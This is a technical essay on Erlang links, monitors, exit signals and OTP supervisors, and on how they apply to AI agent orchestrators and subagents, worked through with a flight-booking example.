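# Erlang supervision trees and linked processes as a pattern for AI agent hierarchies

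## Background: Erlang processes, supervisors and AI agents

Engineers at Ericsson, the Swedish telecommunications company, began developing the programming language Erlang in 1986. An Erlang program consists of processes, small units of execution that each have their own memory and communicate only by sending signals such as messages. Some processes, called supervisors, only start other processes, stop them, and restart them when they crash. Supervisors can also supervise other supervisors, forming a hierarchy called a supervision tree, with the processes that do the program's ordinary work at the ends of its branches.

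Developers of AI agents have begun to copy this design. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools such as a web search or a payment service, and reads the results. In some systems, one agent (the orchestrator) starts others (its subagents) and gives each a task. In outline, this arrangement resembles a supervision tree. *Exploring OTP Patterns for Agentic Workflows* (Mireles, 2026) is a talk for a conference of programmers in Elixir, a language that runs on Erlang's virtual machine. Mireles asked whether supervision and isolation could help make agents reliable, but expressly did not offer Erlang's methods as a solution for everything. That caution is reasonable, because Erlang's designers developed them for telephone exchanges.

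### Telephone exchanges and faulty programs

In the early 1980s Ericsson's best-selling product was the AXE telephone exchange, whose software took a great deal of labour to write and maintain. Armstrong, Virding and Williams recalled in *More than a century of programming* (2013) that the job was to make such systems easier to program without losing the qualities they already had. An exchange may serve many tens of thousands of callers at once, it runs for years, and its engineers have to change the software without switching it off. In *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, Armstrong (2003) gave the typical downtime of an exchange as less than two hours in forty years, or less than three minutes a year.

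Joe Armstrong started work on Erlang in 1986 as an experiment in adding concurrent processes to the logic programming language Prolog. In his 2003 doctoral thesis, he assumed that large programs go into service with mistakes still in them, and asked how a system built from such programs could still behave reasonably.

Engineers already protected against faulty hardware by installing a second copy of the component. This does not work for software because, as Armstrong observed when he announced the thesis on the Erlang mailing list, two copies of a faulty program fail twice, from the same cause. A restarted program also contains the original mistake, so whether a restart helps depends on what sort of error caused the crash. Much of the argument for letting processes crash therefore depends on which errors a restart can fix. In the thesis, Armstrong proposes dividing the system into processes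 that cannot damage one another and providing mechanisms to monitor and restart them.

Ericsson banned Erlang for new products in February 1998 because it preferred other firms' software technology to its own, and released the language as open source that December. By then, the demand for programs that never stop had spread. Armstrong's *A History of Erlang* (2007) notes that when work on the language began, only a few small and obscure fields needed virtually zero downtime. The internet changed this, since a web server that handles millions of requests a day without interruption is similar to a telephone exchange.

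### Processes, actors and OTP

Erlang's runtime system, rather than the operating system, creates and schedules Erlang processes, using very little time and memory. This lets the programmer give every independent activity its own process. Armstrong had in mind systems with about a hundred thousand processes, ten for each of ten thousand simultaneous user sessions.

The *Processes* chapter of Erlang's current manual describes how processes start, communicate and end. One process creates another by calling `spawn` and naming the code the new process will run. The call returns an identifier, the pid, and any process that has the pid can send messages to the new one. The runtime system puts each message in the receiver's queue, and the receiver takes messages out when its code reaches a `receive` expression. The sender continues without waiting, so if it needs confirmation that a message arrived,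 the receiver has to send a reply. A process ends when it has no more code to run, when an error occurs in it, or when an exit signal from another process ends it. It always ends with an exit reason, such as `normal` or a description of the error, which other processes can receive through links and monitors.

An Erlang process cannot read or change another process's memory. A message carries a copy of the data rather than a pointer to the original. Threads in most programming languages share memory, so a mistake in one thread can corrupt data that the others depend on. Armstrong named several benefits of dividing a program into processes, including a clear structure and the ability to use many processors, but considered only fault isolation essential.

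This isolation is limited because all the processes on one machine share a processor and physical memory, so a process that takes too much of either can still harm the rest. Armstrong conceded this and also concluded that if two processes share any resource, an error in one may corrupt it for the other, which bears directly on agents. Isolation also has the drawback that whatever a process holds in its own memory is lost when the process ends. The thesis therefore lists stable storage, which survives a crash, among the things a reliable system must have.

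Carl Hewitt and colleagues proposed the actor model in 1973. An actor is a unit of computation with private state. When it receives a message, it can send messages to other actors, create new actors, and determine how it will respond to the next message. Erlang processes fit this description well, and programmers often call Erlang an actor language, but it is doubtful that Erlang descended from the actor model. *Notes on A History of Erlang* (2008), a blogger's reading of Armstrong's history, points out that the word "actor" never appears in it and infers that the Erlang group arrived at many of Hewitt's ideas independently. The label is harmless unless it leads readers to think that supervision is part of the actor model. Hewitt's definition does not include supervisors, which Erlang's programmers built from processes and signals.

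Erlang's supervisors are part of a set of libraries called OTP, for Open Telecom Platform. Ericsson gave the libraries this name in the mid-1990s, after a very large project to build a new telephone exchange collapsed and the company decided to restart it in Erlang. Little in OTP is specific to telephony. Its core is a small number of *behaviours*, ready-made patterns for common kinds of process, which the programmer completes with code for the particular application. For example, `gen_server` provides a process that keeps some state and answers requests, and `supervisor` provides the supervisor. Armstrong treated the supervision model as the central component of fault-tolerant programs.

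Some developers who use OTP for agents add other techniques to supervision. A post by Mireles with the same title as the talk, which the consultancy Erlang Solutions published in October 2026, combines `gen_server` processes with event sourcing, which records every change of state in a log so that a program can rebuild the state later. The combination suits agents because of what they keep in memory.

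### Agents, orchestrators and subagents

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program that calls the model in a loop. The program first sends the model its instructions, the task, and a description of each tool it may use. The model's reply is either a plain-text answer or a request to call a tool with specific inputs, such as a flight search with a date and destination. If the reply contains a tool request, the program carries it out, adds the request and its result to the conversation record, and sends the whole record to the model again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool call, or when the program reaches a time or spending limit.

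In the simplest design, the model retains nothing between calls. Everything the agent has learned about its task is in the record, which the program running the loop keeps in memory. If that program crashes and nobody has saved the record elsewhere, a new copy of the agent starts with only the original instructions.

The record cannot grow forever either, because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. IBM's *When one AI model isn’t enough* reports that beyond that limit a model loses earlier instructions and its mistakes compound. Performance can suffer before the limit too. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University told IBM that it degrades as an agent's input grows longer, and that handing work to subagents with dedicated roles can help. He gave speed as another reason to use subagents. If a job divides into parts that can run at the same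 time, and the agents are well coordinated, they finish it in a fraction of the time one agent would need. Both conditions are demanding, and many jobs consist of steps that have to wait for one another.

The orchestrator's model usually starts a subagent through an ordinary tool call that includes a description of the task. The program then starts a second loop with a fresh record containing little besides that description. When the subagent finishes, the program returns its final answer to the orchestrator as the result of the call. The orchestrator need not read the subagent's intermediate steps, so they take up no room in its context window.

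Subagents resemble Erlang processes. Each subagent has its own record, as each process has its own memory, and the orchestrator sends it a message and receives one back. D'Souza's *Session 10*, a notebook of exercises for learning Erlang's methods, derives a design for a multi-agent system from these considerations. It gives each agent its own process because an agent can work independently, keeps its own state, and can fail without the others having to stop.

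Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents had been working on research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. That is the same order of magnitude as the many tens of thousands of callers Ericsson's engineers had to provide for, though the figure is Anthropic's count of its own agents and does not distinguish those started by other agents. A caller who is cut off can dial again, but an agent that fails may lose a long record of work and leave unfinished changes behind.

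Such changes are external side effects, which occur outside the agent's own process and persist after it ends, such as a sent e-mail, a payment or an altered file. Erlang's isolation does not cover them. Two subagents running in separate processes can still edit the same files or spend from the same account, and these are shared resources of the kind Armstrong warned about.

It is unclear how often agents make changes that cannot be undone. When Anthropic studied agents in ordinary use, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, according to a summary by the newsletter Latent Space. But the study covered millions of interactions, and at that rate a million tool calls would include 8,000 irreversible ones. The figure also leaves out side effects that take some effort to reverse, such as a change to a file that has an older copy.

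### The travel example

Suppose that a traveller asks an agent to arrange a flight to Lisbon. The agent is an orchestrator that starts three subagents in a fixed order. Search finds a suitable flight, Booking pays for it, and Mail sends the traveller the confirmation. Search keeps running while Booking works, in case the seat has gone and the orchestrator needs another flight. Search only reads web pages, so its external side effects are negligible, whereas Booking and Mail are there to make the payment and send the confirmation, which are both external side effects.

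Drawn by who started whom, the system is a tree with the orchestrator at the top and three subagents below it. It is tempting to call this a supervision tree and put the orchestrator down as the supervisor. In Erlang's terms that would be a mistake. A supervisor follows fixed rules and does no other work, whereas the orchestrator calls a model, interprets results, and can fail like any other agent. An Erlang programmer would more likely make the orchestrator a worker and give the subagents a separate supervisor:

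```
Travel supervisor
├── Orchestrator
└── Subagent supervisor
    ├── Search
    ├── Booking
    └── Mail
```

In this tree, the orchestrator decides what the subagents do, and the subagent supervisor handles their crashes. This separates the decision about what work to assign from the decision about how to respond to a crash, which agent developers easily conflate.

One question is whether a failed agent should restart automatically. In Erlang, the supervisor's restart rules determine this. A new Search agent can repeat the old one's work with only a short delay. If the Booking agent crashes, the payment may already have gone through, but a new Booking agent that starts from the original instructions will still try to pay.

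The other question is whether a subagent should stop when the orchestrator that started it stops. Erlang's links can make it stop, since a dying process sends an exit signal to every process linked to it, but the programmer has to choose where to put them. The restart rules don't determine that choice. For example, a developer might forbid any restart of Booking and still want it to complete a payment after the orchestrator has crashed. If Booking isn't linked to the orchestrator, it can become an orphan, a subagent that keeps running after its orchestrator has ended, and may buy a ticket for a traveller who has since made other plans. A linked Booking may instead stop just after the airline has taken the money, before Mail has been told to send the confirmation.

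## Links, monitors and exit signals

Suppose for now that the orchestrator starts Booking with no supervisor between them. When the orchestrator ends, Booking may end too, receive a message, or keep running without any notice. The outcome depends on whether the two processes are connected by a link, a monitor or neither, on a setting in Booking, and on the orchestrator's exit reason.

### Links

A link is a two-way connection between two processes. When either process terminates, the runtime system sends an exit signal to the other. A process creates a link by calling `link` with the other's pid. Two processes can have only one link between them, so a second call to `link` changes nothing. Either process can remove the link by calling `unlink`.

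A process can also start another and link to it in one step by calling `spawn_link`. The Erlang manual describes this step as atomic, meaning that no other event can occur between the start and the link. If the orchestrator called `spawn` and then `link`, it could crash between the two calls and leave Booking running without a link. If Booking crashed between the calls, `link` would find no process, and the orchestrator would get the reason `noproc` instead of a description of the error.

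An exit signal carries four pieces of information:

- the identifier of the process that sent it
- the identifier of the process that is to receive it
- the exit reason
- the link flag, which shows whether the signal came over a link or from a direct call

A process that has run all its code ends with the reason `normal`. After a run-time error, the reason contains the error and a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress at the time. A process can also end itself with any other value as the reason.

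Exit signals can pass along a chain of links. Suppose the orchestrator is linked to its three subagents, Search, Booking and Mail, and Search crashes. Search's exit signal ends the orchestrator, whose own exit signals then end Booking and Mail. Booking's exit reason describes Search's error even though the two aren't directly linked, because each process in the chain exits with the reason it received.

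Before the runtime system sends these signals, it releases some of the dead process's resources, including its ETS tables, which hold data in memory, and its registered name, which other processes can use instead of its pid to address it. Booking's name is therefore free for a replacement by the time the orchestrator receives Booking's exit signal.

### How a process receives an exit signal

An ordinary message waits for a `receive` expression, but an exit signal can take effect at any point in the receiver's work, and the receiver cannot stop it from arriving. If the signal is fatal, the process runs no more Erlang code, so it cannot save its data or undo a half-finished change.

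A process can alter this by trapping exits, a setting it turns on with `process_flag(trap_exit, true)`. The runtime system then converts most exit signals into messages of the form `{'EXIT', SenderID, Reason}`, and the process stays alive. The manual's rules for all the cases come to this:

| Link flag | Exit reason | Receiver does not trap exits | Receiver traps exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set, but the link no longer exists | Any | No effect | No effect |
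| Set | `normal` | No effect | Message with reason `normal` |
| Set | `kill` | Ends with reason `kill` | Message with reason `kill` |
| Set | Any other | Ends with the same reason | Message with the same reason |
| Not set | `normal` | No effect, unless the process sent the signal to itself | Message with reason `normal` |
| Not set | `kill` | Ends with reason `killed` | Ends with reason `killed` |
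| Not set | Any other | Ends with the same reason | Message with the same reason |

In *Exit signals are funny things*, Virding (2017), one of Erlang's first developers, reported trying some of these cases at the Erlang shell, an interactive prompt that is itself a process. He started a linked process that only slept and sent it an exit signal with the reason `normal`, but it kept sleeping. He then sent the reason `die`, which ended the sleeping process and, over the link, the shell process as well. When he sent `normal` from the new shell process to itself, it ended too, and he asked where the logic was. The manual's rules include this exception but don't explain it.

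The rule that a `normal` exit has no effect on other processes makes sense for ordinary workers. Search ends normally once it has found a flight, and that shouldn't bring down the orchestrator. But the rule applies in both directions, so an orchestrator that ends normally doesn't stop its subagents either.

Trapping also changes when a process reacts. The `'EXIT'` message joins the end of the queue, and nothing happens until the process takes it out. While Booking waits for the airline's reply in code that accepts only that reply, the orchestrator's exit message stays in the queue. This lets Booking finish the current payment before it stops, but it may never stop if the programmer forgot to handle `'EXIT'` messages. Since OTP 28, a process can set an option when it creates a link so that the exit message goes ahead of ordinary ones. This helps when the queue is long, but the process must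 still reach a point where it reads messages.

The manual specifies only that an exit signal takes more than zero time to arrive, so Booking might send a payment after the orchestrator has died but before the signal reaches Booking. The manual does guarantee that signals from one process to another arrive in the order they were sent. If Booking sends the orchestrator a ticket number and then crashes, the exit signal cannot arrive before the ticket number.

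### Direct signals and `kill`

A process can send an exit signal to any process whose pid it has, even if the two aren't linked. The function for this has long been called `exit/2` (the number is the count of arguments), but the current manual calls it `exit_signal/2` in several places. The new name avoids confusion with `exit/1`, which does something else. Carlsson (2014), in *erlang:exit/1 and erlang:exit/2*, had already described the two as completely different functions and thought `signal/2` would be a better name for `exit/2`.

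Hebert (2015) explained in *Strange behaviour of exit(kill)* that `exit/1` raises an exception in the process that calls it. That process can catch the exception and carry on. Otherwise it ends, and its links carry the reason to other processes. `exit/2` sends a signal to another process and does not wait for the result.

A receiver that traps exits turns most direct signals into messages, as it does with signals over links. But a direct signal whose reason is `kill` always ends the receiver, so operators can use it to stop a process that traps exits and then ignores the messages.

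The reason `kill` has no special force when it arrives over a link. In a reply in *Exit signals are funny things*, Alex S. (2017) quoted a second shell session of Virding's, in which one process linked itself to a second that was trapping exits. The first process then called `exit(kill)`, and the second received an `'EXIT'` message with the reason `kill` and kept running. Alex S. concluded that `kill` is special as a signal but not as an exit reason. In the manual's terms, the runtime system checks the link flag as well as the reason, and only a `kill` without the flag cannot be trapped.

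Suppose an operator kills Booking directly. Booking ends with the reason `killed`, and its link sends the orchestrator an exit signal with that reason and the link flag set. If the orchestrator traps exits, it receives the signal as a message and survives. If an untrappable `kill` could spread over links, it would kill even linked processes that trap exits, including any supervisor meant to replace Booking.

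This is a reason to keep the distinction, though the manual does not give it. The manual lists the two treatments of `kill` among irregularities that nobody can now correct without breaking a great deal of existing code. The link flag alone would provide the protection, without the change from `kill` to `killed`. That change lets a receiver distinguish a process that another process killed from one that called `exit(kill)` on itself.

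### Monitors

A monitor lets one process watch another in one direction. When the orchestrator calls `erlang:monitor(process, Pid)` with Booking's pid, it gets back a reference that identifies the monitor. When Booking ends, the orchestrator receives the message `{'DOWN', Ref, process, Pid, Reason}`, which contains that reference and Booking's exit reason. The orchestrator stays alive whatever the reason, and it doesn't need to trap exits. If the orchestrator ends first, nothing happens to Booking.

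Unlike a link, a monitor reports a normal exit even to a process that does not trap exits. If Booking has already ended when the orchestrator creates the monitor, the `'DOWN'` message arrives immediately with the reason `noproc`. A process can also hold several monitors on the same target. Each produces its own message, and the process can cancel one without affecting the rest. Two processes can have only one link between them, so if one part of a program removes it, every other part loses it too.

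A monitor therefore suits an orchestrator that is waiting for an answer. The orchestrator can monitor Search and wait for either a result or a `'DOWN'` message, so a crash in Search does not leave it waiting forever. A monitor is not enough if the subagents should stop when the orchestrator does, because it does not terminate any process.

For that purpose the orchestrator needs a link, but a link also lets a crash in Booking bring down the orchestrator. To prevent this, the orchestrator can trap exits while Booking does not. A crash in Booking then puts a message in the orchestrator's queue, while a crash in the orchestrator still ends Booking. OTP supervisors use the same arrangement with their child processes.

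### What happens to Booking when the orchestrator ends

Suppose the orchestrator ends while Booking, a plain Erlang process with no OTP behaviour, is still working. The orchestrator may crash from an error in its code, end normally because it has no more code to run, or end because an operator sends it a direct `kill`.

| Booking's tie to the orchestrator | Orchestrator crashes | Orchestrator ends normally | Operator kills the orchestrator |
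|---|---|---|---|
| No link or monitor | Continues without notice | Continues without notice | Continues without notice |
| Link, not trapping exits | Ends with the orchestrator's error as its reason | Continues without notice | Ends with reason `killed` |
| Link, trapping exits | Continues, with an `'EXIT'` message giving the error | Continues, with an `'EXIT'` message giving `normal` | Continues, with an `'EXIT'` message giving `killed` |
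| Monitor only | Continues, with a `'DOWN'` message giving the error | Continues, with a `'DOWN'` message giving `normal` | Continues, with a `'DOWN'` message giving `killed` |

If Booking keeps running after the orchestrator has gone, it is an orphan. If it has a message about the exit in its queue, it can at least finish its current work and then stop, provided the programmer has written code for this. Without that message, the only sign that the orchestrator has gone would be a request from Booking that gets no reply.

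A linked Booking process that does not trap exits keeps running when the orchestrator ends normally, and developers are most likely to miss this case. A test that crashes the orchestrator would show Booking stopping as intended. In daily use, however, an orchestrator often ends normally. If the program has no further code after the model's final answer, the process exits with the reason `normal`. If the model then answers "Your flight is being booked" while Booking is still working, the orchestrator exits and Booking keeps running despite the link.

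To close this gap, the orchestrator can wait for its subagents to finish before it ends, or it can end with a reason other than `normal`. The usual choice is `shutdown`, which OTP treats as an orderly stop but which still ends linked processes that do not trap exits, as an error would. The orchestrator can also send each subagent a direct exit signal with the reason `shutdown` before finishing. Sending `normal` would not work, as Virding's sleeping process showed.

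A developer may instead want Booking to stop with the orchestrator except during a payment. One method is to call `unlink` just before the payment and `link` again just after it. Once the link is removed, even an exit signal already on its way from the orchestrator can't stop Booking, because the runtime system discards a signal whose link no longer exists. If the orchestrator has died in the meantime, the call to `link` fails when both processes were on the same machine. If the orchestrator ran on another machine, Booking gets an exit signal with the reason `noproc`. Either way, a Booking that neither handles the failure nor traps exits will end at that point, with the payment made and the ticket number still only in its memory.

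### Parents in OTP

Most Erlang programmers would write Booking with OTP's `gen_server`, which terminates when it receives an exit signal from its parent, even if it is trapping exits. In a plain process, trapping would turn that signal into a message and the process could keep running.

According to Erlang/OTP's *gen_server* reference page, a gen_server process does not trap exits unless the programmer's code turns trapping on. Otherwise, it responds to exit signals like any other process. If its parent exits with an error, the signal sent over the link ends the gen_server immediately, but if its parent exits normally, the gen_server keeps running.

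A `gen_server` that traps exits still ends when its parent exits, whatever the reason, because its main loop checks for the parent's `'EXIT'` message and calls `terminate` before the programmer's code can handle or ignore the message. The developer in Kocoloski (2009), *question on 'EXIT' messages delivered to exit-trapping gen_servers*, reported that his server trapped exits but still called `terminate` and ended, and that changing the exit reason made no difference. Chandru, another member of the mailing list, replied by pointing to the `gen_server` source code, which contains this loop.

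That source code came from an old release, but later evidence agrees with it. In *supervisors, gen_server:terminate/2, and trap_exit*, Youngkin (2015) discussed the rule that a parent's death triggers a call to `terminate` if and only if the server traps exits, and he ran his own tests because he found the official documentation confusing. In *Trap exits to ensure linked process exits?*, an Elixir forum discussion, a developer's experiments also showed that a server that trapped exits always ended when its parent did.

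If the orchestrator has started Booking as a `gen_server`, trapping exits therefore ensures that Booking ends when its parent does, even if the parent exits normally, provided Booking gets to read its messages. Someone who turns on trapping to protect such a subagent may thus cause it to end when it would otherwise have survived. A plain process that traps exits would survive every case in the table above except a direct `kill` to itself.

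Trapping exits lets the server run `terminate` before it ends, and the programmer can use that function to save the task's record or cancel a reservation. The documentation patch *Reword gen server call exit description* specifies that `terminate` receives the same reason as the parent's `'EXIT'` message. It also explains that OTP treats the exit as an error, and writes an error report, unless the reason is `normal`, `shutdown` or a variant of `shutdown` with extra details. An orchestrator can therefore end with `shutdown` and stop its subagents without filling the log with false error reports. When a supervisor stops a server, the supervisor's settings determine how long `terminate` may take.

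"Parent" here means the process that started the server, which may not be the one that gives it work. In the travel example, the subagent supervisor starts Booking, so the supervisor is its parent, not the orchestrator. Booking is unaffected when the orchestrator exits unless the developer has linked the two. If they are linked and Booking traps exits, it receives the orchestrator's exit as an ordinary message, and its own code determines the response.

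### When the connection fails

Erlang processes can run on several nodes, which are separate copies of the runtime system, often on different machines. Links and monitors work the same way across nodes as within one. If the connection between two nodes fails, the runtime system on each side cannot detect whether the processes on the other are still running. It treats them as ended and sends exit signals and `'DOWN'` messages with the reason `noconnection`.

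Lindberg (2019), in *exception exit*, encountered the exit reason `noconnection` while testing how his system behaved when nodes failed. A test program on one node started the other nodes, put a process on each, and halted one of them at random. The test program then died with `noconnection`, even when he wrapped the test in an exception handler. The handler didn't catch the error because the shell process running the test was linked to the processes under test, and exception handlers don't stop exit signals. Larsson (2019) confirmed in the same thread that a link always produces `noconnection` when a node dies and that monitors give the same reason.

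In Lindberg's test the other node was dead, but the manual warns that the process named as the sender of a `noconnection` signal may still be alive, since a broken cable has the same effect on the connection as a halted machine. If the orchestrator and Booking run on different nodes, each can receive this signal about the other while both are running normally. If they are linked and neither traps exits, the network fault terminates both. If both trap exits, or if they only monitor each other, both survive, but the orchestrator cannot determine from the reason whether Booking is still trying to pay. Starting a second Booking may then lead to a second payment.

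A lost connection between nodes can also hide a successful result. Erlang guarantees that signals from one process to another do not arrive out of order, but signals can be lost if the connection goes down. The booking agent may have sent the ticket number just before the break, and the orchestrator may receive only the exit reason `noconnection`. This reason does not prove that the booking failed, so the orchestrator should ask the airline whether a booking exists.

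### Native code and requests already sent

Even on a single machine, ending a process does not always end the work it started. Erlang programs can call functions written in languages such as C, and the runtime system cannot interrupt this native code the way it interrupts Erlang code. According to the manual, when an exit signal reaches a process that is running a long native function, which Erlang calls "dirty" native code, the runtime system marks the process as exiting and releases its registered name and tables, but cannot force the function to stop. It blocks some of the ways the function could affect other processes, such as sending them messages. Otherwise, it relies on the native code to check from time to time whether the process has exited, and to stop if it has.

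Linked processes can receive the exit signal before the native code finishes. For example, if Search runs a small language model through a native library, the orchestrator could receive Search's exit signal and start a new Search while the old model's computation is still using the processor. The signal means that Search will run no more Erlang code, but other work it started may still be running.

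The runtime system cannot stop native code on its own machine, and it has even less control over a request that has gone to another company's server. No link connects Booking to the airline's payment system. An exit signal that ends Booking may close the network connection, but the airline's server may still complete the payment, depending on how the airline wrote its software.

The outcome therefore depends on when the signal arrives. If it arrives before Booking has sent the request, the airline takes no money. If it arrives between the request and the reply, the payment may succeed with no process left to receive the confirmation. If it arrives after the reply, the ticket number is lost unless Booking has stored it somewhere that outlives the process. If an operator kills Booking directly, the orchestrator receives the same exit signal in all three cases, with the same sender and the reason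 `killed`.

Trapping exits can help here because it lets Booking wait for the airline's reply, record it, and then stop. It does not help if Booking receives a direct `kill`, the power fails, or the airline never replies. Once the request has left the machine, only another request to the airline can cancel the payment, and a process must be running to send it.

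## Supervisors: whom they restart, how often, and when they give up

An OTP supervisor traps exits and is linked to every child it starts. When a child exits, the supervisor looks it up in its list of children and follows the rules the programmer wrote there. Its response depends only on those rules, the exit reason and the times of recent restarts.

Armstrong introduced supervisors in his thesis with a simple chain, in which each supervisor stops all its children if its parent stops it, and tries to restart any child that dies. He then extended the chain to a tree of AND and OR supervisors. An AND supervisor has children that depend on one another, so when one dies, the supervisor stops the others and restarts them all. An OR supervisor has independent children and restarts only the one that died.

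Armstrong meant these trees to represent hierarchies of tasks, in which a system that could not perform a task would attempt a simpler one. OTP's supervisor only calls the same start function with the same arguments at each restart, so a new Search agent will attempt the same search. A developer who wants Search to fall back on something simpler, such as a single airline's timetable, has to program this in Search or in the orchestrator.

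### The child specification

Suppose that each trip has its own subagent supervisor and that the developer lists the three subagents in advance. Search begins work at once on the trip's details, while Booking and Mail wait for the orchestrator to send them their tasks. The supervisor's code could look like this:

```erlang
init(Trip) ->
    Flags = #{strategy => one_for_one, intensity => 1, period => 5},
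    Children =
        [#{id => search,
           start => {search, start_link, [Trip]},
           restart => transient},
         #{id => booking,
           start => {booking, start_link, [Trip]},
           restart => temporary},
         #{id => mail,
           start => {mail, start_link, [Trip]},
           restart => temporary}],
    {ok, {Flags, Children}}.
```

Each entry in the list is a child specification. The `start` field names a function that creates the child and links it to the supervisor, and the `restart` field gives the restart type. The reference page, Erlang/OTP's *supervisor behaviour*, defines three types:

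- A `permanent` child starts again whenever it ends, whatever the reason.
- A `transient` child starts again only after an abnormal end, which means any exit reason except `normal`, `shutdown` or `{shutdown, Term}`.
- A `temporary` child never starts again.

A child is permanent if the programmer leaves out the `restart` field. That default suits a server that should always be available, but it is wrong for an agent that finishes its job. If the Search agent were permanent, it would find a flight, exit with the reason `normal`, and immediately begin another search. Armstrong's thesis treated only a non-normal exit as a failure, which is closer to `transient`.

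A transient child needs an accurate exit reason. If Search's program stops because it has reached its spending limit, the developer must choose whether it ends with `normal` or with an error, because the supervisor will restart it only after an error. Booking and Mail are temporary in the code above because a replacement might repeat a payment or an e-mail.

### Restart strategies

When a child dies, the restart strategy determines what happens to its siblings. Erlang/OTP's design guide, *Supervisor Behaviour*, describes four strategies, including the three below. `one_for_one`, the default, restarts only the dead child, like Armstrong's OR supervisor. `one_for_all` restarts every child, like his AND supervisor. `rest_for_one` restarts the dead child and those after it in the list.

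`simple_one_for_one` is a version of `one_for_one` for any number of children that all run the same code and are added one at a time by the program. The travel subagents' supervisor could use it if they all ran the same program with different instructions. This is a natural way to write agents, since the loop around the model can be the same for each.

If all three subagents were permanent, these are the ones that would start again:

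| Strategy | After Search crashes | After Booking crashes |
|---|---|---|
| `one_for_one` | Search | Booking |
| `one_for_all` | Search, Booking and Mail | Search, Booking and Mail |
| `rest_for_one` | Search, Booking and Mail | Booking and Mail |
| `simple_one_for_one` | Search | Booking |

The restart types in the code above change these results. Under `one_for_all`, a crash in Search would still make the supervisor stop Mail and Booking, but only Search would start again, because a supervisor does not restart a temporary child, even one it stopped itself. The orchestrator would get a new flight from Search but have no Booking process to pay for it. A crash in Booking would leave Search and Mail running, since the strategy applies only when the dead child is due for a restart.

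`one_for_one` is the better choice here, even though Booking depends on Search for a flight, provided that the orchestrator addresses Search by a registered name, because a restarted Search will have a new pid. Once the orchestrator has passed the flight on, Booking no longer needs the Search process. Under `one_for_all`, a web page that crashed Search could interrupt a payment for a flight Search had already found.

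### Start order, stop order and time limits

A supervisor starts its children in the order they are listed and waits for each start function to return before it calls the next. If one fails while the supervisor is starting, the supervisor stops the children already running and then exits. A `gen_server`'s start function returns when its `init` function has finished, so an agent that makes its first model call inside `init` delays every sibling after it. The supervisor also waits for that call when it restarts the agent, and it cannot respond to another child's crash until the call returns.

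When a supervisor stops, it ends its children in reverse order: Mail, Booking, then Search. It sends each worker an exit signal with the reason `shutdown` and waits for the worker to end. If this takes longer than 5,000 milliseconds, the supervisor sends a `kill` signal. The developer can set a different time limit, choose `brutal_kill` to skip the `shutdown` signal, or choose `infinity` to wait indefinitely.

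The five seconds help only a child that traps exits, because the `shutdown` signal ends any other child immediately. They may also be too short for an agent. If the airline takes 20 seconds to answer a payment request, the `shutdown` message will still be in Booking's queue when the `kill` arrives, and Booking will end without recording the ticket number. A limit of 30,000 milliseconds would allow for that delay. `infinity` would allow for any delay, but the whole tree could not stop until Booking did, which might never happen if the airline didn't reply.

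A supervisor normally stops its children one after another, so three unresponsive subagents with the default five-second limit can take 15 seconds to stop. A `simple_one_for_one` supervisor may have many children, so it stops them in parallel. The wait is about five seconds however many there are, but the order is undefined, so a subagent may still be using another when that one stops.

For a child that is itself a supervisor, the default shutdown limit is `infinity`. According to the Erlang/OTP guide, a shorter limit can cause a race in which the lower supervisor unlinks its children but dies before it has stopped them. Those children would be orphaned, even though every process in the tree had a supervisor.

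### The restart limit

A child that crashes on every attempt would restart forever without a limit, so each supervisor has a restart intensity, which allows at most `intensity` restarts in `period` seconds. When a crash would exceed that limit, the supervisor stops all its children and exits with the reason `shutdown`. Erlang's default is one restart in five seconds. Elixir's is three in five seconds, according to a reply in the forum discussion *Understanding process links*.

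*Optimize restart intensity calculation* (Scott, 2021) simplified the code that counts restarts. The supervisor keeps a list of the times when it restarted a child. When a child needs restarting, the supervisor removes times older than the period, adds the current time, and counts the entries. If the count is no higher than the intensity, it restarts the child; otherwise it gives up.

The supervisor keeps one list for all its children rather than one per child, as shown in the source code of Klarna's *brod_supervisor3.erl*, a modified copy of an older OTP supervisor. If Search and Mail were both permanent, a crash in Search and another in Mail two seconds later would together exceed the default limit. Siblings that restart because another child crashed do not add to the count, as the forum reply explains for `rest_for_one`.

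These rules work well for a process that crashes as soon as it starts, but agents often run for minutes before they fail. Suppose a web page with an unusual layout crashes Search 120 seconds into every attempt. At each crash the previous restart is 120 seconds old, so the supervisor removes it from the list, counts one restart, and starts Search again. Search will restart 30 times an hour without exceeding the default limit, and each attempt uses two minutes of model calls.

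A setting that catches this failure follows from the counting method. Let *d* be the time between crashes in seconds, *I* the intensity and *T* the period. The supervisor gives up when its list contains *I* + 1 times. With regular crashes, the oldest of those times is *I* × *d* seconds old, and it is still in the list only if

*I* × *d* ≤ *T*

When *d* is 120, an intensity of 1 requires a period of at least 120 seconds, and an intensity of 3 requires at least 360. In general, a supervisor gives up on regular crashes only if they are no more than *T*/*I* seconds apart, or five seconds with the default settings.

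An intensity of 3 and a period of 600 seconds would be reasonable for Search. Search would crash after 120, 240, 360 and 480 seconds, and the supervisor would give up at the fourth crash. It would still give up if the crashes were up to 200 seconds apart, which allows some extra time for a new Search to start and for slightly longer attempts.

Erlang/OTP's guide recommends considering both the largest acceptable burst of restarts and the rate that is acceptable indefinitely. A limit of five restarts in 30 seconds permits a burst of five but a long-term average of at most one restart every six seconds. A limit of one restart in six seconds gives the same long-term rate but does not permit two restarts in quick succession. The guide advises against a limit of five restarts in an hour, because the supervisor would give up over a crash almost an hour after a short burst. It suggests a period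 of five or ten minutes instead.

That advice is barely enough for a slow agent. With an intensity of 5 and a crash every 120 seconds, the required period is exactly ten minutes. If Search also needs one second to start, the crashes are 121 seconds apart and the required period rises to 605 seconds, so a supervisor with a ten-minute period never gives up.

The default can also be too strict. If the language model provider has a brief outage, Search may crash one second into each attempt. The supervisor restarts it once, immediately, and gives up at the next crash, two seconds after the start. The supervisor in Klarna's file has an extra setting for such cases. When a child with this setting exceeds the limit, the supervisor stays alive and tries to start the child again after a delay the programmer chooses. This gets past an outage, but it also means the supervisor never gives up on that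 child.

A longer period can cause unnecessary shutdowns when many agents share a supervisor, because unrelated crashes count toward the same limit. If a supervisor allows three restarts in 600 seconds and has a hundred subagents that each crash independently about once a day, there will be a crash every 864 seconds on average. But two or three times a day, four crashes will fall within 600 seconds by chance, and the supervisor will stop all hundred subagents.

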